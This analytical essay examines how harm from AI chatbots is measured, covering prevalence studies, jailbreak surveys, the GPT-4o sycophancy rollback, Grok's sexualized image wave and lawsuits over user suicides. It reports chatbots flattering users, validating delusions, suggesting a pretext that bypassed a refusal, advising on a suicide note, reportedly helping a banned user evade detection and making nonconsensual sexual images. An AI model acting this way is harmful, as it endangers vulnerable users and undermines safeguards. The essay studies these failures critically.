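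Percentage reductions can be more reliable than prevalence figures, because a detector with constant errors similarly distorts measurements taken before and after a change. The comparison is valid only if the company doesn't change the detector or its definitions, and OpenAI cautions that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

A company can also miss problems it doesn't look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators at first searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. Their records from that period could show very few users in crisis even if there were many.

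### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

A conversation can harm someone without any sign of a crisis, for instance by encouraging a false belief about their family. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for this kind of harm in 1.5 million claude.ai conversations from one week of December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads the user to false beliefs, or to value judgments or actions that don't fit the user's own values.

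A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The researchers worked from summaries of groups of conversations to protect users' privacy.

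About 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Claude could, for example, confirm a user's belief in a government plot against them. About 0.3% of conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the first kind and 300,000 of the second. The 0.3% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.15%, because the 0.3% counts conversations rather than people and covers many kinds of trouble besides suicidal intent.

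Rates differed widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use. A chatbot's overall average could therefore improve just because more programmers used it, even if it treated people with marriage problems no better.

The study also has rare evidence of what happens after a bad answer. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, in some cases ending a relationship or preparing a public announcement because of it. In another 0.018%, the user showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as by sending a message drafted by Claude that they regretted. These figures are relevant to e in the expected-harm formula, but they don't estimate it, because nobody knows which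 of these people would have believed or done the same thing without Claude.

Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, since a person who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but the rating model's errors could also have made the reported rates too high. The model, Opus 4.5, reportedly came within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so it could still have labeled many moderate cases as severe. Such errors could greatly inflate a category as small as 0.076%. The confidence interval for distorted beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, is narrow because the sample is huge, and it does not account for rating errors.

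A company that relied on low user ratings to find these conversations would miss many of them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted distorted beliefs, presumably because the users still believed them. Ratings were well below average only in conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, and those signs often included regret.

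In the same sample, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the subjects where it was already most frequent. The models may have become worse in this respect, users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kinds of people who rate conversations may have changed. Sharma and colleagues can't tell which, so the trend is weak evidence that any particular model did more harm.

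### What people ask for when they ask for something harmful

Public collections of conversations give some idea of what people with harmful aims want. Chen and colleagues used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations from a free website where people could try and compare chatbots. They also used WildChat, which comes from a free service whose users agreed to let researchers publish what they wrote.

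The researchers wanted to know how difficult the harmful requests would be to carry out, because their measure of expected harm depends on it:

Expected harm = severity × Pr(execution | model response)

The second term is the probability that someone carries out the threat once the model has answered. They assume it falls as execution cost rises. This cost covers the expertise, equipment and time a person would need, as well as legal obstacles. The language model gpt-oss-120b rated it from 1, for writing a threatening message, to 5, for developing a biological weapon. It also rated severity.

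Harmful prompts had an average cost rating of 1.35 in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 1.13 in WildChat. The average in four common safety benchmarks was about 1.47 times as high, with two benchmarks averaging 1.5 and 1.6 and the other two averaging 2.1 each. This suggests that the benchmarks contain too many difficult crimes to represent everyday misuse, although a ratio of ratings doesn't mean that the benchmark crimes would take 1.47 times as much money or effort.

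The two collections may describe casual misusers fairly well but leave out most of the serious attackers governments worry about. Someone planning a chemical attack would be foolish to use a service that publishes its users' conversations. Curious people and people who want free sexual or offensive content have less reason to avoid it.

Chen and colleagues also claim that models more reliably refuse to help with threats that are hard to carry out than with easy ones. They call this "inverse risk calibration", because of two equally severe threats, the easier one is more likely to happen. In their example, a small open model from OpenAI gave prohibited help on 6.9% of requests with severity 3 and cost 1 (easy to carry out), but on none with severity 3 and cost 5 (hard to carry out). The model was also generally more likely to help with easy threats at most other levels of severity.

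Another result in the same paper complicates the claim. In a different model, Llama 3.2 3B, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was strongest for the most difficult threats, fairly strong for the easiest, and weakest in between. If that pattern predicts refusals, this model should be most vulnerable to threats of middling difficulty rather than the easiest ones.

Even if models refuse easy threats less often, that isn't necessarily a mistake, because the formula from Chen and colleagues leaves out marginal risk. Anyone can write a threatening message without a chatbot, but help with a difficult crime could determine whether it succeeds.

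The ratings are another weakness. On 115 prompts that people also rated for cost, gpt-oss-120b gave the same rating as they did 68% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because where most prompts have a cost between 1 and 3, a rater who always answered 2 would nearly always be within one level.

Averaging over thousands of prompts would cancel out most random errors, but not systematic ones. A language model might overrate the difficulty of a crime when the prompt mentions a frightening weapon, as benchmark prompts often do, and underrate it when a real user asks the same thing vaguely. A check on 115 prompts is too small to rule that out, and Chen and colleagues report no similar comparison with human ratings for severity.

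### How many people try to get past safeguards?

There is no good estimate of what share of users attempt jailbreaks with harmful intent, or of how often they succeed. The most useful figures on attempts come from *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025), a survey of 906 adults in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. In the summer of 2024, 13.7% of those who answered the question said they had once tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, and 14.0% said they had tried several times.

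In the survey, 28% of all participants had tried to get around a refusal, but many had never been refused. Among those who had, roughly two-thirds tried to get around the refusal, so persistence seems to be normal behavior rather than a sign of criminal intent.

The motives support this. Similar numbers of people wanted to be entertained, explore the chatbot's limits, or get specific information, and some gave more than one reason. One participant was writing a book with a gory scene. Another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of what they found.

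The 28% is far too high as an estimate of malicious use. It also can't be compared with OpenAI's weekly figures, because it covers everything a person had ever tried. It may miss people who didn't want to admit what they had asked for, and the survey didn't measure how often attempts succeeded.

In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analyzed 2.2 million public conversations and counted 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks and 36,288 successful ones. Taken at face value, these counts would supply the missing success rate: people attempted a jailbreak in about 5% of conversations and succeeded a third of the time.

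Their definition makes both figures unusable for this purpose. A conversation counts as a successful jailbreak if software rates both the user's and the model's words as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's words are toxic, regardless of the user's intent. If a user swears at the chatbot and gets a polite reply, the conversation therefore counts as an unsuccessful jailbreak. A polite request for help with a weapon isn't counted at all, even when the model provides that help.

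Creo and colleagues also found that these jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, and inferred that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated attacks become. But we would expect the supposed jailbreaks to be simple if many of them are just rude conversations. The sample is also unusual, since nearly 90% of it comes from LMSYS-Chat-1M and an earlier version of WildChat, and another 3.5% from events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where participants came to test the models' defenses.

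### Do a few accounts make most of the harmful requests?

Neither study shows whether a few people make most of the harmful requests, because the survey had no question about how many attempts each person made and the public collections were analyzed by conversation rather than by person. The answer greatly affects how many requests account bans can prevent. Suppose a service receives 10,000 harmful requests a month. If 100 accounts make 9,000 of them, banning those accounts early could prevent most of the requests. If 10,000 accounts make one request each, banning each account after its first request prevents none of them.

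Without identifying anyone, companies could publish the share of harmful requests that comes from the most active 1% of offending accounts. This figure would need careful interpretation because one person can open many accounts. If a banned attacker returns with five new accounts, for example, harmful use might look less concentrated even though the same person is responsible.

Jailbreak success rates would be harder to publish, because a company can count only the successes it detects. If its filter misses a jailbreak, the conversation is recorded as an ordinary one. An attack that is better at evading the filter can therefore lower the recorded success rate even though more attempts succeed.

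A company's records also don't show what people do after they leave. Suppose a company records 1,000 harmful requests a month, strengthens its safeguards, and then records 400. The other 600 requests may never have been made, or the people who would have made them may have downloaded an open-weight model and removed its safeguards. In the second case, they now get more help than before, and no company has a record of it. The company's data would be the same in both cases, but the safeguards prevented harm only in the first. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to follow the same people across services, for instance by surveying them before and after the change, but the most dangerous users are the least likely to take part.

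## What happened when a default was changed

When a company changes a default for everyone at once, researchers can estimate what the default was worth without following individual users. The people, their intentions and the other tools available to them are nearly the same the day after the change as the day before. In the expected-harm formula, only b changes much, so any rise or fall in harm should mostly reflect the new default. This is probably the closest anyone will get to a direct measurement, but it requires someone to count the harm. OpenAI's before-and-after figures from October 2025 count replies rather than harm.

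A simple before-and-after comparison is unreliable if something else changes at the same time. News coverage can attract people who had never thought of making a risky request, which raises q. The company may change several things in the same week. Users may take their requests to other services, where the company can't count them. Suppose a new safeguard halves the failure rate in a week when publicity multiplies risky requests by ten. Recorded harm rises fivefold, and the comparison makes the safeguard look harmful.

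### The flattering ChatGPT of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that unintentionally made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

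Users received these answers without getting past a safeguard, so any harm the answers did came from default behavior. OpenAI gives no estimate of that harm, but many people were certainly exposed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions 500 million weekly users. At the rate OpenAI reported later that year, 0.07% of them, or about 350,000 people, would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If the update doubled their risk of serious harm that week from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, 35 more people would have been hurt. They would have been scattered around the world, so no country's health statistics would reveal the increase.

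Users' reports can't provide the missing evidence. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. But once people had heard that ChatGPT would praise almost anything, some presumably gave it terrible ideas to test it. The number of alarming answers people shared therefore depends partly on publicity.

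The episode was still a better natural experiment than most, because the default changed and then changed back. If signs of harm in users' conversations rose on April 25 and fell again after the rollback, any other cause would have to have started and stopped on the same dates. OpenAI could make that comparison from its own records. But it would have trouble identifying which part of the update was responsible, because several things changed at once, including how the model used feedback, memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI suspects that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the problem worse.

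Before the launch, OpenAI had run an A/B test, in which some users got the new version of GPT-4o while others kept the old one, so publicity and outside events affected both groups equally. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The test was well designed, but it measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' verdict. The safety tests that could have blocked the launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. A company that relied only on such tests could release the same fault again.

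### Sexualized images made with Grok

Counts are much better for the Grok episode because the chatbot posted its images in public. Grok belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In December 2025, xAI introduced image editing that let people on X ask Grok, in a reply, to alter a stranger's photograph. Grok posted the altered picture in the same thread. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted 311,762 Grok images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31.

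Publicity probably caused most of that fourteenfold rise, because Grok had already been making such pictures. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers about 20,000 Grok images collected from December 25 to January 1 for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit. In 53% of them, someone appeared in minimal attire. Anyone could already have used the weak default, and Musk's post made a huge audience aware of it. An evaluator who had measured q in mid-December would have badly underestimated the harm in January.

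The Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, sexualized women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the group behind the *Fake Friend* tests, classified 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualized, which implies just over 3 million in total. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children. According to *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue*, the center didn't examine users' prompts, so it couldn't tell whether a picture was already sexual before Grok edited it.

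Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over 24 hours in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, not far from the Times's average of 200,000. The center's estimate for children is less certain. It found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to more than 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

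Nearly all the images in the January wave seem to have come from people who didn't need to bypass any safeguards. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) says that users "did not need to circumvent the system", because Grok responded to simple requests. An ordinary refusal would have stopped many of these users, at least on the first attempt. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Reuters reporters later sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Competitors therefore already had this safeguard, but a worst-case test would have assigned it little value, because a skilled person could make such pictures with other software.

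### Before and after the restrictions

Around January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on its platform to paying subscribers. About five days later, it said that Grok's account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) later studied the images Grok still produced after these restrictions. They collected 2 million public Grok conversations and analyzed the roughly 50,000 in which Grok had made an image.

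| Who counted | Dates | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec. 25–Jan. 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Dec. 29–Jan. 8 | Sexualized men, women or children | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan. 1–7 | Sexualized women | At least 41% of images |
| AI Forensics | Jan. 13–14 | People in minimal attire | Below 10% of images |
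| Fontana and colleagues | Feb. 19–Mar. 27 | Requests to sexualize a real person that Grok fulfilled | About 3% of image conversations |

The two AI Forensics figures give the best comparison because they use the same measure. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% in two weeks. The number of such images probably fell by more. Verified users had made 22% of the images before the subscription rule and made virtually all of them afterward. If those users kept making images at the same rate, total output fell by 78%. A drop in the revealing share from 50% to 10% would then mean about 96% fewer revealing images.

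It is harder to say which restriction caused the fall. It had already happened by January 13 or 14, when X announced its ban on revealing edits, though X may have switched on the filter before announcing it. The subscription rule may also have removed people who were joining in for fun, or they may have grown bored. By then regulators in several countries had opened investigations and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, which could have discouraged users who posted under their own names. The timing suggests that the restrictions had a large effect, but a two-week comparison can't separate it from the effects of other events in that period.

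The 3% is not directly comparable with any earlier figure. Fontana and colleagues counted a case only if the user had explicitly asked for a sexualized image of a real person and Grok had complied, so an image of an invented woman in a swimsuit wouldn't count. They have no sample from before the restrictions and can't say whether this kind of abuse rose or fell. Their method does give a reason for caution about the January counts, because a human reviewer confirmed only 1,526 (58%) of the 2,643 conversations that an AI model had flagged. Excluding the 57 confirmed cases in which the user claimed to be the person in the picture lowers the share from 3.05% to 2.94%.

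Their study also has rare evidence on whether a few accounts make most of the harmful requests. The confirmed cases came from 839 users. The 170 who made more than one such request accounted for 56.2% of the cases, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3%. Banning those nine accounts early could have prevented up to a fifth of the cases in the sample. We might expect this pattern if the restrictions drove away casual users and left committed ones. But nobody measured the concentration in January, and it may have been just as high then.

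### Where the users went

People could still get the images from Grok's own app and website, because the restrictions applied only to Grok on X. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the app still made pictures without a subscription. When the Reuters reporters sent the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another in mid-January, it produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests, often after they had told it that the person didn't consent. In late January it did so for 29 of 43. The drop from 82% to 67% could easily be due to chance. AI Forensics found that the images available on the app and website were far more explicit than those on X.

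Nobody has published a count of how many people moved from X to the app, so the 96% can't be used as an estimate of harm prevented. But it seems unlikely that everyone moved. Other tools were available before Grok's wave began. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports more than 10 million visits to ten leading "nudifier" websites in October 2025. Those sites hadn't met all the demand, since millions of images followed on X as soon as people could make one just by posting a public reply. Many of these people had probably never looked for a specialized tool, and some would not have bothered to find one afterward.

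Someone who wants an audience will also find a private tool a poor replacement. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that a common motive was to humiliate the woman in the picture, and that people posted the images publicly to hurt her as much as possible. On X, Grok made and published the picture in one step. Under the restriction, a person can still make the picture in the app, but has to save it and post it themselves, and might have second thoughts or lose the account.

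IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that by June, researchers were telling WIRED that Grok's newer filters appeared to have reduced the undressing of real people. Such images had noticeably declined on X, and users of deepfake forums were complaining, but explicit fakes of famous women remained on Grok's service. The complaints are a good sign, because people who could easily have switched to an equally good tool would have had less to complain about.

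Committed users behave differently. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examines what happened after MrDeepfakes, a major site for fake sexual videos, shut down in May 2025. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which made publishing such material a federal crime. On three other sites, the study compares the sections for fake or AI-generated sexual images with a weighted mix of other pornography sections that had followed a similar trend beforehand. This method, called a synthetic control, estimates what would have happened without the law and the shutdown.

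One site's deepfake section received 737 more posts a week than expected, and an adult request board on 4chan received about 3,300 more. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86.1% asked for fake sexual images. The 4chan result has a p-value of 0.10, the lowest possible with only ten boards to compare.

The study is strong evidence that the law and the shutdown didn't deter these communities, but weaker evidence that users simply moved. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Even if it was much busier near the end, its former users probably can't account for 737 extra posts a week on a single site. That site's growth also began in mid-March, before the House vote. Better AI image tools may have increased posting in the deepfake sections without affecting the other pornography sections, and the method would wrongly attribute that growth to the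 law and the shutdown.

### Smaller packs of painkillers

Medicine has a longer record of a barrier that was easy to get around. In September 1998 the British government limited packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen), a common painkiller, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops, but a determined person could still buy several packs. Overdoses can destroy the liver, and many people who overdosed had acted on impulse with tablets they already had at home.

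Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, examined deaths in England and Wales from 1993 to 2009. They used an interrupted time series, which compares deaths after the law with the number expected from the earlier trend. There were about 17 fewer deaths per quarter than expected (95% confidence interval 9 to 25), or 765 fewer over 11 years, a drop of 43%. When they assumed that deaths would not have risen without the law, the drop was 36%.

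The main criticism came earlier, from Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*. They agreed that paracetamol deaths had fallen but found that deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants had fallen similarly, so perhaps fewer people were dying of drug overdoses for some unrelated reason. Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that readers might well be puzzled by this conclusion when paracetamol deaths had dropped from an average of 212 a year to 154.

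The aspirin comparison is weak, because the law limited aspirin packs too, so we would expect a similar fall if the limits worked. The antidepressant comparison is a more serious problem, because antidepressants are prescribed and the law didn't cover them. In the longer study, deaths from other drugs fell by 25%, but without the sudden drop seen in paracetamol deaths in late 1998, and adjusting for them barely changed the result. However, that drop disappears if we date the change to January 1998, when manufacturers began altering the packs. Researchers also found no effect on deaths in Scotland. The law probably saved lives in England and Wales, though perhaps fewer than 765.

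It is hard to tell whether people switched to other methods. A systematic review, *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, gives a ratio of 0.60 for paracetamol suicides after the law compared with before, and 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) for suicides by other methods. The second ratio doesn't rule out substitution, because other methods accounted for roughly 4,700 deaths a year and the law prevented an estimated 68. If all 68 people had died in another way, deaths by other methods would have risen by only about 1.5%, which is within the interval.

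Hospital visits in Oxford for nonfatal paracetamol overdoses didn't fall, averaging 567 a year before the law and 602 after it. *UK legislation on analgesic packs* (Hawton and colleagues, 2004) found that large paracetamol overdoses became 20% less common in the second and third years after the law. People apparently kept overdosing on the same drug, but took fewer tablets and were more likely to survive. In the formula, the law had little effect on q and mostly lowered e, the chance that the act led to a death. Ibuprofen overdoses increased, with little or no effect on deaths, which shows that substitution can still leave people safer if the alternative is less dangerous.

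A larger obstacle doesn't always help. Ireland limited packs to 24 tablets in pharmacies and 12 elsewhere, but Gunnell and colleagues found no major difference in the size of overdoses between the two countries, because people in Ireland generally took more packs. Withdrawing a drug has a much greater effect on deaths from that drug. Britain withdrew the prescription painkiller co-proxamol between 2005 and 2007, and *Six-Year Follow-Up of Impact of Co-proxamol Withdrawal in England and Wales* reports that deaths fell from 228 a year before the withdrawal to 19 a year in 2008–2010.

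### When a small obstacle works

These cases suggest that a small obstacle works best on people who act on impulse or don't care enough to make an effort. Smaller packs limited how much paracetamol people had at home when they acted on impulse. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, supports smaller packs for impulsive overdoses but describes them as unlikely to reduce repeated ones. The Grok wave consisted largely of people willing to type one sentence, whereas users of deepfake forums had accounts, habits and other people to help them.

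An obstacle can work even when there are many alternatives, if they take more trouble or do less damage. X's restriction was weak in this respect because the same company offered a more permissive app for free. The restriction was stronger against people who wanted to humiliate someone in front of an audience, because the app didn't publish the result for them.

An obstacle also needs to last longer than the impulse. If impulses fade at a steady rate and last 30 minutes on average, only about 14% of people still want to act after an hour's delay. If a planned attacker's intention lasts a year on average, the same delay stops only about one in 9,000. Delay may even help planned attackers, who can use the time to compare models, recruit help or look for a jailbreak. The paracetamol limit applied again at every purchase, but an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak meets no further obstacle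 of that kind.

Even for impulsive people, a chatbot's refusal is a weaker obstacle than a small pack. A person can reword a request in seconds, and Grosse and Ebert's survey showed that persistence after a refusal is common. A small pack limits how much someone has even if they want more, but a single complete answer may be all a person needs, and they can keep it or pass it on. A temporary account lock, or a limit on how quickly someone can retry, would be closer to what the smaller packs did. Either could also cut off a person in crisis from what may be the only thing they are talking to, a risk that a shop doesn't face.

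The analogy doesn't fit flattery like GPT-4o's. Most users hadn't asked ChatGPT to endorse their worst ideas and had no reason to look for another chatbot that would. Restoring the earlier model could protect them without deterring anyone, so it could help even if impulses didn't fade and alternatives were easy to find.

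## Documented cases of people harmed or helped to do harm

Lawsuits, news investigations and AI companies' threat reports on misuse show how a small number of people got harmful answers, which totals for a whole population don't. The table sorts seven cases by what the person had to do: nothing, offer an easy pretext, make a sustained effort, or use a model without effective safeguards.

| Case | What the person had to do | Whose account it is |
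|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16, who died by suicide in 2025 | Nothing for many replies, an easy pretext for at least one | His parents' lawsuit, which OpenAI disputes |
| Zane Shamblin, 23, who died by suicide | Nothing | A lawsuit |
| A woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 | Nothing | Her parents' lawsuit |
| The Tumbler Ridge school shooting, 2026 | Return after an account ban, reportedly with the chatbot's advice on avoiding another | Journalists and a government lawsuit |
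| A China-linked hacker who used Gemini, 2025 | An easy pretext | Google |
| A Chinese state espionage campaign, 2025 | Sustained effort, though the pretext was easy | Anthropic |
| Malware that Russian military hackers used in Ukraine, 2025 | Use an openly available model | Google |

The rows based on lawsuits follow the plaintiffs' accounts, and a complaint is an accusation rather than a finding.

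### Adam Raine and the easy pretext

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died the following April. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents allege that the chatbot, then running GPT-4o, became his closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help him write a farewell letter. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it.

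Adam's parents say ChatGPT often answered dangerous questions directly, sometimes adding a crisis line number. They say that it once held back at first, but answered after Adam gave a harmless reason for asking, which ChatGPT itself had suggested.

OpenAI replied in court in November 2025 that Adam had misused ChatGPT and intentionally worked around its safety filters. It also argued that the chatbot had pointed him to help more than 100 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* connects the alleged misuse to the harmless reason Adam gave. OpenAI also cited its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

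That last argument may matter in court, but it doesn't help measure a safeguard. If breaking the terms of use made someone an attacker, every suicidal person who told ChatGPT about their plans would be an attacker, and no response to them could count as failing a vulnerable user.

The 100 referrals are better evidence, but they need to be compared with how often Adam mentioned suicide. The Raines count 213 mentions, so ChatGPT referred him to help about once for every two. Not every mention calls for a crisis line, and a referral doesn't undo a dangerous answer that follows it. The referrals do show that the safeguard worked some of the time, as one would expect of a partial mitigation.

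It is harder to say whether the pretext made Adam an attacker. He said something untrue to get an answer, so on a strict reading the exchange falls outside default behavior. But the pretext took only one sentence, the idea came from the product, and Adam was the person the safeguard was meant to protect. A company that leaves such exchanges out of its tests for vulnerable users will miss a foreseeable way those users could be harmed.

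A sensible rule would consider the information the system already had. Suppose 10,000 people give a harmless reason for asking a dangerous question, and 200 of them are at risk. Half of those 200 disclosed suicidal plans earlier in the conversation, while only 0.5% of the other 9,800 wrote anything similar. A model that rejects the stated reason only after such a disclosure would protect 100 people at risk and wrongly refuse 49 others. A model that always rejects it would protect all 200 but wrongly refuse the other 9,800.

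After a disclosure, then, the chance that the person is at risk is about 67%, compared with 2% for the whole group. A failure after a disclosure should count against the model's default behavior, whatever purpose the user gives. If a stranger gives the same purpose in a new conversation and the model believes it, the failure is closer to an ordinary jailbreak, and a fair test would report it with an attacker budget of one extra message.

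### Long conversations and ignored warnings

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it conceded that its safeguards work better in short exchanges. In long ones, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also acknowledged that its filters sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

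These are general admissions, and OpenAI doesn't accept that they explain Adam's death. But they do suggest that the safeguards can fail without a deliberate attack. If a safeguard weakens as a conversation gets longer, it is most likely to fail for people who talk to the chatbot for hours. The Raines allege that Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025.

They also allege that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. If those scores were accurate probabilities, at least about 100 of the flagged messages concerned self-harm. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. Yet the software rated the last photograph he sent as having a 0% risk of self-harm.

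A system that judged each message separately could therefore have missed the most urgent one, though simply counting flags would have given months of warning. By 2026, OpenAI was giving ChatGPT short safety summaries of a user's earlier conversations. OpenAI reports that the summaries improved safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. Graders gave the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some users may get more guarded answers because of something they never wrote.

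OpenAI argues in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines' complaint quotes parts of the chats that need more context. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. Its filing cites his statements to the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

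That argument is about whether the failure caused the harm (e in the expected-harm formula), not how often the safeguard fails (b). A long history of suicidal thoughts may suggest that the harm had other causes, but a bad answer is also most dangerous for people with such a history.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. Coordination determines where the cases proceed and lets one judge handle their common questions, but it doesn't decide who is right.

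### Cases with no pretext at all

The Shamblin family filed suit in Los Angeles in November 2025 over the death of a 23-year-old. The central allegation, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), is that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, quotes the chatbot's affectionate and approving farewell when he indicated that it was time to end his life.

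He had stated his intention openly in that exchange, so the reply was a failure of default behavior, not the result of a jailbreak. *Raine* may leave room for argument about who counts as an attacker, but *Shamblin* suggests that the problem would remain even if OpenAI won that argument.

The epilepsy case differs in that the user may not have seemed distressed. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the woman's parents allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. A question about changing a dose looks like thousands of harmless ones. Neither jailbreak tests nor tests built around signs of suicidal intent would include it. If the allegation is accurate, the answer was also far more likely to lead to harm than most bad answers, because someone who trusts the advice can follow it at home with medicine they already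 have.

### Tumbler Ridge: detection without consequences

In February 2026, a shooter attacked a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings. Months earlier, OpenAI's safety systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account. OpenAI banned the account but didn't alert the police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized. British Columbia's government sued the company in California in September, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

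Why OpenAI did not alert the police is disputed. Other plaintiffs allege that some employees recommended alerting them and were overruled by OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles politics and public policy. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

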